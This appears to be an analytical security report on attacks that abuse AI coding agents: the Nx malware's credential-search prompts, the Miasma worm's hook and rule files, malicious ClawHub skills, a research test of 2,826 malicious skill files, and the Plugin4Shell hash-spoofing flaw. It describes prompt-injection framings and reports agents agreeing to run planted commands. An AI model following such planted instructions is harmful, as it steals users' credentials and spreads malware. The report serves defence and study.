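According to Wiz, using agents made the attack more flexible and might have helped it avoid detection, but also made it less reliable. Malware scanners look for code that searches for wallets and keys, so they may be less likely to flag an English request passed to a program that developers use all day. An agent can also adapt its search to the machine and judge whether an unfamiliar file is likely to matter, whereas a fixed script finds only what its author anticipated.

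The attacker could also change the search by rewriting the prompt. Wiz found at least three prompts in the versions of Nx that the attacker published over about two hours. An early prompt listed cryptocurrency wallets and key files. A later one described the search as an authorised security test, which seems to have backfired, since Wiz links that wording to models refusing. The last asked for configuration files and excluded source code.

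The agents gave the malware no access that it didn't already have, although Kurmi writes that it used them to "bypass traditional security boundaries". The agents ran under the same account as the install script, which could have searched the same folders. The early prompt listed the file names to look for, so an ordinary search command could have found many of the files, without the risk of an agent refusing.

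### Counting the victims

The malicious versions of the main `nx` package were online for 4 hours and 12 minutes, until npm removed them at 10:44 p.m. Kurmi's figure of 5 hours and 20 minutes includes the time until Nx revoked the compromised account's access, about an hour later. Two less important packages stayed online until the next morning.

A user reported the malware on GitHub two hours after the first release, but nobody on Nx's team noticed for almost another hour and a half. In the meantime, the attacker published two more versions. The malicious versions lacked the signed record of origin that Nx's recent releases carried, but npm installed them anyway. The missing record later helped the team work out that the versions hadn't come from its own build system.

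Some victims had no projects that used Nx but had Nx Console, a VS Code extension that installed the latest version of `nx` just to check its version number. Opening the editor was enough to run the malware, and pinning Nx to a safe version in a project wouldn't have prevented it. Wiz's *s1ngularity* (2025), its first report on the attack, found that the malware often reached developers' machines this way and had also run in automated builds.

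The two most detailed counts come from Wiz and from GitGuardian's *The Nx s1ngularity Attack* (2025). GitGuardian monitors GitHub for leaked secrets and could analyse repositories that GitHub had taken down.

| | Wiz | GitGuardian |
|---|---|---|
| Victims or repositories | Over 1,700 users | 1,346 repositories, of which 1,079 contained a detected secret |
| Distinct secrets | Over 2,000 | 2,349 |
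| Share with a coding agent installed | About 50% of victims | 33% of compromised systems |
| Result of the agents' search | Files stolen in under a quarter of cases | A list of files on 95 of 366 systems (26%) |

The totals for secrets agree fairly well. The victim counts differ partly because Wiz counts people and GitGuardian counts repositories. The malware could create several repositories for one person if it ran more than once, which would make the repository count higher than the user count. GitGuardian's count is lower, so it probably missed some repositories. GitGuardian also treats each of its 1,079 repositories as one compromised system, which is only an approximation.

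Both counts leave out people whose data the malware collected but couldn't upload. The malware needed a GitHub token from the victim's machine to create the repository, so without one the data never left the computer. Nobody knows how many such victims there were.

### How often the agents complied

GitGuardian's figures give the clearest success rate. The malware tried to use an agent on 366 systems, and the requested list appeared on 95 of them. If those 366 systems are the 33% that had an agent, the search produced a list on fewer than one in ten of all compromised systems.

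Wiz's "under a quarter" probably measures something different from GitGuardian's similar figure. Wiz had data on more than a thousand victims and found stolen files from the agents' lists in 250 cases, so its percentage seems to cover all victims, including those without an agent. If so, the agents in Wiz's sample produced some files about half the time, roughly twice GitGuardian's rate. Neither company describes its method in enough detail to explain the difference.

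GitGuardian suggests that many agents refused, and reports that some explicitly declined to take part in what looked like credential theft. Wiz found that Claude rejected almost a quarter of requests and that Gemini refused less often. It also found that other attempts failed because the agent had no valid login or a faulty MCP configuration, or because the user's account had run out of credit.

Folder limits also helped. Almost a quarter of the attempts with Gemini failed because, by default, it could work only inside the project's folder. The `--yolo` flag turned off the approval prompts but not this limit. In many other cases, with all three agents, the search covered only Nx's own folder and returned the same 14 or 15 harmless files. An attempt could therefore count as a success because it stole files, even if those files were worthless to the attacker.

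The agents accounted for at most about one in twenty of the more than 2,000 secrets stolen. In more than 20,000 files stolen through the agents' lists, Wiz found fewer than 100 distinct valid secrets, mostly for AI services and cloud platforms. It saw no successful theft of cryptocurrency wallets, although the early prompt included instructions to look for them. The ordinary code in the install script took nearly all the other secrets, including the GitHub tokens that made the later attacks possible.

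These results come from the models and default settings of August 2025, so they don't show how current agents would respond. A refusal by the model offers limited protection once malware is running, because developers whose agents refused still lost every token that the script could take by itself.

### The second wave

GitHub disabled the repositories of stolen data on the morning of 27 August, after they had been public for about eight hours, according to Wiz. Disabling the repositories did not revoke the leaked tokens. Wiz found that almost 90% of the leaked GitHub tokens were still valid a day later, and almost 80% on the evening of 29 August. The share fell to about 5% only after GitHub revoked tokens in bulk.

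On 28 August, an attacker began using those tokens to rename victims' private repositories and make them public. By 29 August, Wiz had counted 400 affected accounts and 5,500 exposed repositories, while GitGuardian had counted 10,767 repositories. Wiz later raised its count to at least 480 accounts, two thirds of them belonging to organisations, and more than 6,700 repositories. Neither company explains the gap between their counts. Kurmi reports that the attacker also copied organisations' repositories into compromised users' accounts, and one company may have included these copies while the other did not.

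The exposed repositories contained far more secrets than the first wave had taken. GitGuardian found 82,901, of which 11,168 still worked. Wiz contacted more than 50 large affected organisations, and most replied that this was their first warning. Nx had posted notices in the repositories of stolen data, but those repositories were in employees' personal accounts, where a company's security staff were unlikely to look.

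A smaller incident followed on 31 August, when two compromised accounts published more than 500 repositories belonging to a single organisation.

### From a stolen token to a cloud account

Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* covers a 2025 breach in which one theft led to a much deeper intrusion. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, investigated the breach. Google Cloud attributes it to a group it tracks as UNC6426 and traces the entry to a compromised npm package.

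Wiz's *Exploitation of s1ngularity exposed cloud keys for lateral movement* identifies the package as Nx and describes the attack. The group used a developer's stolen GitHub token to explore the company's repositories, then used a legitimate tool to extract more secrets from its build system. The company had configured its Amazon Web Services account to trust GitHub workflows, and the group abused that trust to obtain temporary cloud credentials. It went from the developer's machine to full control of the cloud environment in about 72 hours.

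According to Wiz, the coding agent helped find the GitHub token. That is possible, since the token could have been in a file the agent listed. But the install script also requested GitHub's stored token directly, so the intrusion may not have depended on the agent.

Like trusted publishing, the cloud connection had no permanent key to steal, but an attacker who can act through a trusted workflow can still request new credentials. Companies that use such connections therefore need to restrict which workflows can request credentials and what those credentials allow.

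## The Miasma worm: code that runs when a project is opened

On 5 June 2026, someone used a Microsoft contributor's compromised GitHub account to add five files to Azure/durabletask, a public repository for software that manages long-running jobs. The files were part of Miasma, a worm, which is malware that spreads from one victim to the next. If a developer opened the altered project in a coding tool, the malware could steal the tokens on their machine, even if they didn't install a package or ask an agent to do anything. The earlier Nx malware included prompts for installed agents, but most of Miasma's files worked without a model.

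### The five files in durabletask

*Miasma Worm Hits Microsoft Again* (Kurmi, 2026) describes a commit that added five files. Its message described a change to the source code, but the commit changed none, and a false date made it look six years old. Four of the files were settings for developer tools, and each pointed to the fifth, a 4.6 MB JavaScript program that steals credentials.

| File | Tool | How the payload starts | What decides to run it |
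|---|---|---|---|
| `.claude/settings.json` | Claude Code | A hook at the start of every session | The framework |
| `.gemini/settings.json` | Gemini CLI | A hook at the start of every session | The framework |
| `.vscode/tasks.json` | VS Code | A task set to run when the folder opens | The editor |
| `.cursor/rules/setup.mdc` | Cursor | A rule that presents the payload as a required setup step | The model |
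| `.github/setup.js` | None | This file is the payload | Not applicable |

Claude Code, Gemini CLI and VS Code run the command themselves once the user has trusted the folder. In Cursor, the program ran only if the model read the rule and followed it, as Claude Code did with Axiom's setup notes. Nobody has published how often Cursor's models did so.

Cursor users may also have been exposed to the VS Code task, because Cursor is built on VS Code and reads the same task files. VS Code's Workspace Trust feature blocks automatic tasks until the user trusts the folder. Particle News, citing the company Oasis Security, reports that Cursor ships with this feature off. If that was still the default in June, opening the folder in Cursor was enough to run the task, regardless of how the model responded to the rule.

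In repositories belonging to the developer Ionut-Cristian Florescu, the worm also added a test command that ran its payload. An agent asked to run the tests would have started the payload, and running tests was the riskiest of the four tasks in Zhu and colleagues' experiment. SafeDep's *Config Files That Run Code* describes two more triggers, in the settings for Composer and Bundler, the package managers for PHP and Ruby.

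Florescu (2026), in *The Bot That Never Was*, decoded the payload from his own repository without running it. The payload looks for GitHub and npm tokens, keys for the main cloud services and password-manager data. On a build machine, it can also read secrets from the memory of the running job. It uploads what it finds to public GitHub repositories that the attacker creates. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the malware in some later packages also included text meant to mislead AI-based scanners.

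Deleting the infected project doesn't always remove the malware. Tenable reports that Miasma also searches the developer's home folder for AI tool settings and adds its own session-start hook there. Those personal settings can apply to every project the developer opens, including clean ones.

### From one stolen token to the next

Miasma needs a GitHub token with write access to repositories. It uses the token to list every repository the token's owner can change, then commits the settings files and payload to them. When another developer downloads or updates one of those repositories and opens it, the payload runs with that developer's permissions and steals their tokens. The worm then repeats the process with the repositories those tokens can reach.

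On 3 June the worm altered five of Florescu's repositories within 49 seconds. The best known, a table component called mantine-datatable, had about 1,225 stars on GitHub. His password and two-factor login did not protect against a stolen token.

When Florescu heard in May that a related worm was spreading, he wiped both his laptops and reinstalled everything. But wiping a computer does not revoke the GitHub tokens stored on it. SafeDep's *Miasma Worm* reports that, according to GitHub's logs, the attacker used a token created on 17 January for GitHub's command-line program. GitHub groups all of a user's tokens for such a program under one authorisation, and revoking a single token leaves the others working. Florescu had replaced individual tokens but had not revoked the authorisation, so the January token still worked in June.

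It's less certain how the attacker got that token. In *Miasma Worm Targets AI Coding Agents via GitHub Repos*, SafeDep noted that a repository for stolen data had appeared about 25 seconds before the first change to Florescu's code, and took this as a sign that the theft had just happened. But the logs show that the token dated from before he rebuilt his laptops, which makes an earlier theft more likely. SafeDep's later account suggests that he had installed a poisoned dependency during the TanStack attack in May.

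The worm also altered side branches, which maintainers seldom look at. SafeDep examined 808 commits that introduced the payload and found that all but three carried the real maintainer's name and email address. Their dates ranged from 2013 to 2026, to fit each branch's history. Anyone who can push a commit can put any name and date on it, so maintainers have to search every branch for the payload file itself.

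SafeDep published a list of 123 infected repositories on 5 June. Six days later, 86 of them (70%) still contained the payload, 21 were clean, and 16 had become unavailable. The maintainers of the deployment files for MeterSphere, a testing platform, had cleaned the default branch on 8 June but left the payload on three other branches.

### When a worm like this grows

A worm spreads for as long as each victim leads, on average, to more than one new victim. For the route through project settings, a rough formula is:

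**new victims per victim = repositories reached × developers who open each one × share whose tools run the file**

The table below is an illustration, not an estimate of Miasma's real growth. The figure of five repositories comes from Florescu's personal account, where the worm altered that many. SafeDep's scan on 11 June found 123 infected repositories across 56 accounts, or about 2.2 per account. The other inputs are invented, because nobody has measured them. "Developers" means people the worm has not already infected and whose tokens can write to other repositories.

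| Illustrative case | Repositories reached | Developers opening each | Share whose tools run the file | New victims per victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 5 | 2 | 20% | 2.0 |
| Fewer tools run the file | 5 | 2 | 8% | 0.8 |
| Each token reaches fewer repositories | 2.2 | 2 | 20% | 0.88 |

In the starting case, the number of new victims doubles each round, so one victim leads to 1,024 new ones in the tenth round. If the share falls to 8%, the worm dies out after about five victims, including the original one. If instead each victim has 2.2 repositories, it dies out after about eight. A defence can therefore stop the spread without protecting everyone, provided it brings the product below one.

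Different people influence each factor. Tokens with narrower access limit how many repositories one theft exposes, and cleaning every branch quickly reduces the number of developers who open an infected copy. The share of those developers whose tools run the file depends mostly on how frameworks and editors handle project settings.

Victims vary widely around this average. SafeDep's list includes student coursework and small personal projects, which few people besides the owner are likely to open. It also includes the website of a Nigerian bank and the code of a cryptocurrency exchange, which whole teams may work on. One infected repository with many users can restart an outbreak even after many other infections have failed to spread.

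The formula also leaves out infected packages. On the day the worm altered Florescu's repositories, it published malicious versions of 57 npm packages, according to SafeDep. Each could infect people who never opened the package's source code. Miasma could therefore have kept spreading even if infections through project settings alone would have died out.

### Trust prompts on familiar projects

Accounts differ on whether victims saw a warning. *Your agents answer to Hades* (Fogel, 2026) says that several of the triggers run without prompting the user, and Kurmi writes that the payload runs as soon as the repository opens. SafeDep reports more precisely that in most cases the command runs after the user is asked once whether they trust the folder. Once the user has said yes, Claude Code doesn't ask for separate approval to run a session-start hook.

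That question can protect people from a stranger's project. Datadog Security Labs' *Before the first prompt* (2026) describes an earlier campaign in which fake recruiters persuaded developers to download a project and trust it, after which VS Code ran a malicious task. A suspicious developer could have refused to trust the project. But durabletask belonged to Microsoft, so a developer opening a fresh copy had good reason to trust it. The prompt asked about the project's authors and did not indicate that someone else had used an author's account to make the latest change.

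People who had already trusted the project would usually have seen no prompt. In February 2026 the security company Mindgard told Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that their coding agents record trust for a folder's location, not its contents. A developer who trusts a folder in January and downloads a colleague's changes in June therefore accepts any new program that those changes configure the agent to start. Mindgard's *Approve Once, Exploit Forever* demonstrates this mainly with MCP servers. SafeDep found that Gemini CLI warns the user again after hooks change but that Claude Code did not.

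All three companies closed Mindgard's reports without treating the behaviour as a security flaw. Anthropic argued that trusting a folder includes trusting what people later add to it, and that teams should catch bad changes through code review. Miasma avoided code review by pushing its files directly to the repositories. OpenAI objected that repeated prompts would lead users to approve them without reading. The concern is fair, since Claude Code users already approve nearly all permission prompts, but Mindgard replies that these settings rarely change once a project is running. In 2025 Cursor fixed a similar flaw in its MCP approvals within thirteen days of learning about it, and VS Code also asks for approval again when an MCP server's settings change.

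In February, a member of the VS Code team had defended the trust prompt, arguing that Workspace Trust is the protection against such attacks and that its warning is strongly worded (Visual Studio Magazine, 2026). He added that turning off automatic tasks by default would help less than it seems, because a trusted project can run code in other ways. Miasma's test command supports this point. But his defence depends on users knowing which projects deserve trust, and a stolen account makes a trustworthy project dangerous without changing anything the prompt shows. VS Code has since made it easier to look through a new folder before trusting it (GitHub, 2026), which helps users who know which files to check.

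The tools also make it easy to approve a project quickly. Help Net Security's *One keypress is all it takes to compromise four AI coding tools* reports that the trust prompts of Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Cursor's command-line agent and GitHub's Copilot CLI all have "trust" selected by default. On a build server, Claude Code shows no prompt because nobody is there to answer it. Fogel considers build servers the worst case because the payload runs unattended on a machine that holds the secrets used to publish software.

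### Approving a hook by its content

Trusting a folder lets Codex read the project's hooks but not run them. OpenAI's *Hooks* explains that the user must first review each hook's exact definition. Codex then stores a hash of the definition, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone edits the text, and skips any new or altered hook until the user has reviewed it. Datadog Security Labs reports that this check first appeared in Codex version 0.129.0, and the full review screen at startup in version 0.131.0.

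The commit to durabletask contained no settings for Codex. If it had added a similar hook, Codex would have skipped it until the developer approved it, even on a computer where the developer had trusted the project for years. A request to approve a new command is easier to question than a general request to trust Microsoft's authors, because the project had previously worked without that command.

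Codex checks the hook's definition but not the program that the definition starts. If a project already has an approved hook that runs a setup script, an attacker can replace the script without changing the hook, and the fingerprint will still match. This matters for malware like Miasma, whose hook is one short command while the harmful code is in another file. Mindgard proposes also fingerprinting the files that a setting refers to, which would cover the replaced script.

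A project can also start programs without hooks. Datadog Security Labs put an MCP server in a project's Codex settings, and Codex started it as soon as the project opened, without a hook review. For Claude Code, they used project settings to change where the computer looks for programs, so Claude Code's routine call to Git, the version-control program, ran a file from the repository instead. Both programs ran without a response from the model or approval of a shell command.

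Claude Code had no equivalent of Codex's hook review when Datadog Security Labs published these tests in August 2026. Fogel notes that companies can use a managed setting to block hooks from projects and allow only those that administrators have approved. This setting would have stopped Miasma's hook in Claude Code, but developers who also used VS Code would still have been exposed to the task there.

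### Were all 73 repositories infected?

GitHub disabled 73 Microsoft repositories in 105 seconds on 5 June, between 16:00:50 and 16:02:35 UTC. That time included a gap of almost a minute, so an automated system must have disabled them. According to many reports, the worm had infected all 73. The Hacker News calls all of them compromised, and so does the headline of Pires, Zi and colleagues' *Miasma worm targets Microsoft, compromises 73 GitHub repositories*.

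Published analyses show malicious code in only two of the 73 repositories. Kurmi shows the malicious commit in Azure/durabletask, and SafeDep found the same kind of hook in Azure-Samples/llm-fine-tuning. SafeDep searched only default branches, so it could have missed infections on other branches.

Microsoft said it had "temporarily removed some repositories as we investigated potential malicious content" and had restored some of them after review. It also notified a small number of customers who might have downloaded material from the affected repositories. The statement leaves open whether every repository on the list was infected, since Microsoft may have disabled some as a precaution.

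Analysts also disagree about how GitHub chose the 73. Kurmi checked 16 similar Microsoft repositories, along with the one for durabletask's Python version, and found them all still online. He concludes that GitHub targeted the 73 precisely. OpenSourceMalware's *Miasma Blight Reaches Microsoft*, which published the first list, points to outliers such as the documentation for Windows drivers and concludes that GitHub selected repositories by ownership. The system could also have disabled every repository that the compromised account could change, which would explain the outliers and the omissions, but nobody has confirmed this.

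SafeDep writes that the attacker hid the durabletask commit in a dormant branch, where few people would have opened it. But SafeDep's search, which covered only default branches, also found the hook in that repository, so an ordinary download may have included the files.

For most outsiders, the immediate harm came from the shutdown. Many companies' workflows use one of the disabled repositories, Azure/functions-action, to deploy software to Microsoft's cloud, and those workflows stopped working at once. Pinning the action to an exact version would not have helped, because the whole repository was unavailable. A Microsoft employee first suggested that the shutdown was due to a breach of GitHub's policies, then twelve minutes later called it an "internal management issue".

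GitHub suspended Florescu's account on 4 June but left his infected repositories online, so he couldn't remove the payload himself. He regained access on 8 June.

### From Shai-Hulud to Hades

Miasma descends from Shai-Hulud, a worm that spread through npm packages and GitHub repositories in September 2025 and returned that November. A smaller version, Mini Shai-Hulud, followed in 2026. HaystackID cites the internet company Akamai's assessment that Miasma is a variant of Mini Shai-Hulud, which a criminal group called TeamPCP had released publicly in mid-May. On 1 June, researchers reported finding Miasma in 32 of Red Hat's npm packages. Two days later, it reached Florescu's repositories.

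On 8 June, researchers identified a later form of the same campaign, called Hades, in Python packages used mainly in biology. Those packages can start the malware when a developer runs Python. Like Miasma, Hades then uses stolen tokens to plant settings files in other repositories. Fogel found that it looks for the files of fourteen AI tools, including Codex, Copilot and Cline. He also notes that published analyses describe differently built payloads, so more than one version may have circulated under that name.

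The evidence that TeamPCP was responsible is strongest for an earlier attack on durabletask. On 19 May, someone uploaded three malicious versions of its Python package to PyPI within 35 minutes. Kurmi reports that the malware connected to a domain TeamPCP was known to use. A copycat could have run the group's published code, but would have had little reason to connect it to the group's server.

The evidence for the June commit is weaker because its payload didn't depend on an outside server, so there was no domain to trace. Kurmi links it to the May attack through the contributor's account. The attacker may have kept a working token because nobody had replaced all the stolen credentials in May, or the worm may have infected the contributor again. Kurmi also considers the possibility that the attacker used someone else's token and forged the contributor's name, which would largely remove the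 link between the two attacks.

SafeDep calls the loader in Florescu's repositories a "byte-level match" for Miasma. This identifies the malware but not the people using it, because anyone could have adapted TeamPCP's code after mid-May. OpenSourceMalware itself calls the worm's connection to the Microsoft shutdown circumstantial. Attribution became harder on 8 June, when several compromised accounts published Miasma's toolkit, according to Fogel. The code alone therefore could not show who was responsible for a further wave on 24 June, which updated more than 20 versions of npm packages in under three seconds, according to ThaiCERT's *Miasma Malware Campaign Found Hiding Malicious Code in More Than 20 npm*.

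### Why revoking the token first could delete a victim's files

Revoking a stolen token immediately, which is the usual response, could have harmed people infected with Hades. Fogel describes a background service that the malware installs to keep checking whether the stolen GitHub token still works. If GitHub rejects the token, the service deletes the user's home folder, which usually holds their documents and projects. The service stays active for about 72 hours.

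Fogel studied the malware's code without running it, and relies on analyses by StepSecurity and Florescu for this behaviour. None of these accounts describes a victim who lost files this way. Even so, the precaution is a small inconvenience compared with losing a home folder.

Fogel recommends disconnecting the infected computer from the network, removing the background services and the stored copy of the token, and only then revoking the token. The attacker can use the token from another machine to infect more repositories until it is revoked, so the cleanup has to be quick. Florescu's case shows that the developer should then revoke the program's whole authorisation on GitHub, because an older stolen token may still be valid.

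## Skill and plugin marketplaces: malicious and swapped add-ons

Developers also install instructions and code for their agents. A skill is a folder of instructions, often with scripts, for doing a particular task. A plugin is a bundle that can contain skills, hooks and connections to MCP servers. Developers find both in marketplaces, some of which let almost anyone publish.

Some add-ons are malicious from the start, including hundreds of skills on the ClawHub marketplace in early 2026. Attackers also replace trustworthy add-ons with malicious ones, as someone did in October 2026 with the copy of Claude Code's editor extension that Cursor was distributing.

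### ClawHavoc

ClawHub supplies skills for OpenClaw, the AI agent that the tampered Cline release installed. Snyk (2026) notes that coding agents such as Claude Code and Cursor use skills too. At the time, anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish a skill on ClawHub by submitting a file of instructions, and nobody reviewed it first.

Secure Blink dates the first malicious uploads to 27 January 2026. Within a week, Oren Yomtov of Koi Security had audited all 2,857 skills on ClawHub with the help of his OpenClaw assistant, according to SC Media. He found 341 malicious skills, of which 335 appeared to come from a single campaign that Koi named ClawHavoc.

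A ClawHavoc skill looked like a useful tool, such as a cryptocurrency tracker or YouTube video summariser. Its instructions listed another program as a prerequisite. The Hacker News (2026) reports that this false prerequisite installed Atomic Stealer, malware that steals data from Macs.

Suppose someone installs one of these skills and asks the agent to summarise a video. The agent reads in the skill that it needs a helper program, which is actually malware. If the agent can run commands, it may install the malware itself. Otherwise it may pass the setup instructions on to the user, who wants the summary and has little reason to doubt the agent's explanation. Snyk later analysed a ClawHub skill that relied on the user in this way. A sandbox around the agent doesn't help in that case, because the user runs the malware outside it.

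Training a model to ignore instructions from outsiders doesn't help much against malicious skills, because the user installed the skill so that the agent would follow its instructions. Many legitimate skills also need another program to work, so an instruction to install one doesn't show that a skill is malicious.

Snyk considers skills more dangerous than ordinary packages. Its better argument is that a skill can do harm through plain English, which scanners built to inspect code may miss. It also says that ordinary packages run in isolation, which is wrong for npm, where an install script has the developer's full permissions unless something blocks it.

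OpenClaw's creator responded to the campaign by adding a way for users to report skills. Reporting depends on users noticing a problem, and password-stealing malware gives few signs. VPN Central's *ClawHavoc Poisons OpenClaw ClawHub with 1,184 Malicious Skills* reports that many of the skills stayed online after takedowns and had thousands of downloads. As with the tampered Cline release, downloads don't show how many people ran the malware.

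### How common malicious skills are

Counts from early February 2026 differ widely. VPN Central reports 1,184 malicious skills from 12 accounts, one of which had published 677. *SkillGate* (2026) puts that total at roughly 20% of the skills on ClawHub. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research team, cites an estimate of about 17% by the security company Bitdefender. Snyk scanned 3,984 skills from ClawHub and a second marketplace, skills.sh, and confirmed 76 as malicious. A study of community registries, cited in *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026), confirmed 157 among 98,380.

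| Count | Skills examined | Malicious skills | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi | 2,857 | 341 | 11.9% |
| Bitdefender, cited by Unit 42 | – | – | About 17% |
| VPN Central, with the share from *SkillGate* | – | 1,184 | About 20% |
| Snyk | 3,984 | 76 | 1.9% |
| Study cited by Yang, Fu and colleagues | 98,380 | 157 | 0.16% |

If 1,184 skills were 20% of ClawHub, the marketplace listed about 5,900, roughly twice as many as Koi had found a few days earlier. Uploads were rising quickly, to more than 500 a day by Snyk's count, but this growth probably doesn't explain the whole difference. The larger total may include skills that ClawHub had already removed.

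Snyk's count of 76 is a minimum because it includes only skills that a person confirmed as malicious. The 0.16% figure is a better guide to skills in general than to ClawHub in February, when attackers were uploading malicious skills in bulk.

Snyk's ToxicSkills survey found security flaws in 1,467 of 3,984 skills (36.8%), including API keys left in by mistake. It found critical flaws, a category that includes exposed secrets as well as malware, in 534 skills (13.4%). The scanner detected prompt injection in 2.6% of ClawHub's skills. Snyk's headline misstates these results as prompt injection in 36% of skills and 1,467 malicious payloads. Eight of the 76 confirmed malicious skills were still on ClawHub when Snyk published its findings.

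All 76 contained malicious code, and 91% also contained prompt injection. Attackers can combine the two, for example by using injected text to tell the agent that security warnings are only part of a test, then instructing it to run a script that steals credentials.

Benign skills can also expose an agent to attack. Snyk found that 17.7% of ClawHub's skills fetch material from third parties, such as web pages, where an attacker could plant instructions. Its scanner also found that 2.9% load instructions or code from an outside server each time they run. Whoever controls the server can change what the skill does after a reviewer has approved it, just as the attacker in the Axiom demonstration could change the DNS record.

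### A test with 2,826 malicious skill files

Yang, Fu and colleagues (not the group behind *Trojan Horse*) tested how coding agents respond to malicious skills. They took 471 Linux commands from Atomic Red Team, the library Liu and colleagues had used in their test of rule files. Six language models each wrote a harmless-sounding description of every command, which produced 2,826 skill files. Each file presented its command as a check the agent had to run before any other work.

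The researchers put each file in a repository and asked an agent to build a simple web app. They told the agent to look through the available skills first and carry out any necessary steps without asking questions. They tested Google's Gemini CLI and Alibaba's Qwen Code with approval prompts off and a two-minute limit.

| | Gemini CLI | Qwen Code |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-Coder-Plus |
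| Completed runs | 2,816 | 2,813 |
| Attack success rate | 95.5% to 96.1% | 71.6% to 74.0% |
| Success rate for commands that send data out | 95.5% | 38.5% |
| Runs in which the agent recognised an attack | 17 (0.6%) | 95 (3.4%) |

These rates mostly measure what the agents said they would do. Yang, Fu and colleagues counted a run as a success if the agent stated that it would run the command, and they confirmed that a command had been executed in only one of the 5,629 runs. They attribute this to the two-minute limit and to a sandbox that restricted changes to files. That is plausible, but they didn't repeat the test with more time or a looser sandbox. They call their definition of success conservative, but it is more lenient than that of Zhu and colleagues, who counted a theft only when the data reached a server.

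The figure for Qwen Code is also less certain than its narrow range suggests. Three small language models read the record of each run and voted on whether the attack had succeeded. Their separate votes gave Qwen Code rates of 22.4%, 72.3% and 94.8%. Qwen often mentioned the required check and then started on the web app without saying whether it would run the command. One researcher labelled a sample of the disputed runs without seeing the votes, and those labels implied an overall rate of 70.9%, close to the majority vote.

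In one example, Gemini CLI and Qwen Code received the same skill, which described its command as routine setup. Gemini said it would run the command because the project's guidelines required it. Qwen opened the script, saw that it would read a system file listing the computer's users, and refused. Such refusals were rare. When Qwen didn't agree to a command, it had usually overlooked the instruction or gone straight to the web app. In 74 runs, it skipped the command as irrelevant to the task, which Gemini never did.

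An attacker wouldn't need an advanced model to write these files. Descriptions by Llama-3-8B, a small model anyone can download, worked about as well as those by OpenAI's commercial models. But every file used the same "required check" framing, and the user's request encouraged the agents to act on the skills they found. The researchers didn't test Claude Code, Codex or Cursor, so the rates are weak evidence about those agents.

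### Why marketplaces pin plugins

Checking an add-on before installing it doesn't protect the user from later changes. An author can add malicious code to a popular plugin, or an attacker can take over its repository. AIR Security, which sells protection for agent add-ons, calls such takeovers SkillJacking. Its *Plugin4Shell* cites the company's earlier research, which reported that 925 skills already in use were hijacked through their repositories, affecting 134,000 agents.

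Marketplaces try to prevent this by pinning each plugin to the exact version they reviewed. They identify the version by its commit hash, a 40-character fingerprint that Git calculates from the project's files and history. The owner can keep publishing new versions, but the agent should install only the pinned one until the marketplace approves another.

### Plugin4Shell

On 17 September 2026, Or Nevo, Dor Granat and Niv Hoffman of AIR Security disclosed that Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI didn't check whether they had received the pinned version. Constantin (2026), in *Plugin4Shell*, explains how a repository's owner could take advantage of this. With invented, shortened hashes, the attack on the first three agents goes as follows:

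1. The marketplace reviews a plugin at commit `4f1c` and pins it to that hash.
2. The repository's owner creates a branch and names it `4f1c`. The latest commit on this branch contains malicious code, and its real hash is `9e70`.
3. The agent asks Git for `4f1c`. The name now matches both a commit and a branch, and Git picks the branch.
4. The agent installs the malicious code and reports that it has installed the plugin at `4f1c`.

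The attack works because the agent treats the name it requested as proof of what it received. The attacker hasn't broken the hash, since no other code could realistically produce `4f1c`. The fix, which Constantin describes as a single line, is for the agent to get the real hash of the fetched code from Git and stop if it isn't `4f1c`.

Gemini CLI had a different flaw with the same result. It fetched the right commit, but a branch with a certain name could then cause it to install different code.

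The attacker must control the plugin's repository, either as its owner or by taking it over, and the victim must use that plugin. AIR calls the attack "zero-click" and writes that it needs no user interaction. *Plugin4Shell* (Sakis, 2026) adds that it works without a click only if automatic updates are on.

The service that hosts the repository must also accept branch names that look like commit hashes. GitHub rejects them, so the attack on Claude Code, Codex and Copilot requires a plugin hosted elsewhere. Probably far fewer people had such a plugin than the millions of agents that AIR says the flaw left vulnerable. The restriction on branch names doesn't affect the attack on Gemini CLI, which uses a different branch name.

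| Agent | Status |
|---|---|
| Claude Code | Fixed in version 2.1.179 |
| Codex | Fixed in version 0.146.0 |
| GitHub Copilot | No fix as of 21 September 2026 |
| Gemini CLI | Google will not fix it because it is retiring the product |

Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) still listed some agents as fixed and others as unfixed on 6 October. Copilot users should check whether a fix has come out since then. If none has, they can turn off automatic updates and use only plugins hosted on GitHub. Gemini CLI users can also turn off automatic updates, but using only plugins hosted on GitHub doesn't protect them.

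Pinning is becoming more important for companies that use Copilot. KBY Technologies' *GitHub Copilot Plugin-Only Setting and Agent 365 Audit Streaming* reports that, in November 2026, GitHub gave administrators a setting that requires skills, hooks, MCP servers and extensions to come through plugins. The setting lets a company control its developers' add-ons in one place, but a flaw in how Copilot installs plugins would affect all of those add-ons.

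### A tampered Claude Code extension in Cursor's marketplace

Anthropic publishes an extension that lets developers use Claude Code inside a code editor. Cursor users can install it from Cursor's own marketplace, which serves cached copies of extensions from Open VSX.

On 29 October 2026, an attacker put malicious copies of the extension directly on that cache. The copies were available from about 2:27 a.m. to 1:35 p.m. Pacific time. Cursor's *Security notice* estimates that they reached at most 5,000 users. The original notice named only version 2.1.313. Cursor added version 2.1.312 the next day, so users who had checked only for 2.1.313 needed to check again.

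The malicious extension collected details about the computer, including the user's name, working folders and the names of environment variables, and sent them to the attacker. It also tried to open a lasting back door through SSH, a standard way to log in to a computer remotely. It added the attacker's key to the list of keys accepted for login, tried to turn on the SSH service, and set up scripts to reconnect about once a minute.

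The back door failed on most computers because turning on the SSH service requires administrator rights, which the extension seldom had, and because the attacker's code contained errors. The scripts could stay on the computer after the user uninstalled the extension, so Cursor published a program to remove them and told affected users to replace any credentials accessible from their computers.

### How agent logs led to the marketplace

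Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*, published on 13 November, reports that the attack on the marketplace began when an attacker obtained a key that Cursor had given to Fireworks AI, a company that runs and trains AI models for others. The attacker used the key to copy agent traces, which are detailed records of agents' sessions, from a storage area. The traces came mostly from 2025 and from users who had not turned on Privacy Mode.

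A few of the traces still contained credentials. The attacker used them to get into some of Cursor's internal tools, which held archived source code, customer support emails and credentials that users had sent to the support team. One of the stolen credentials let the attacker change files in the marketplace's cache.

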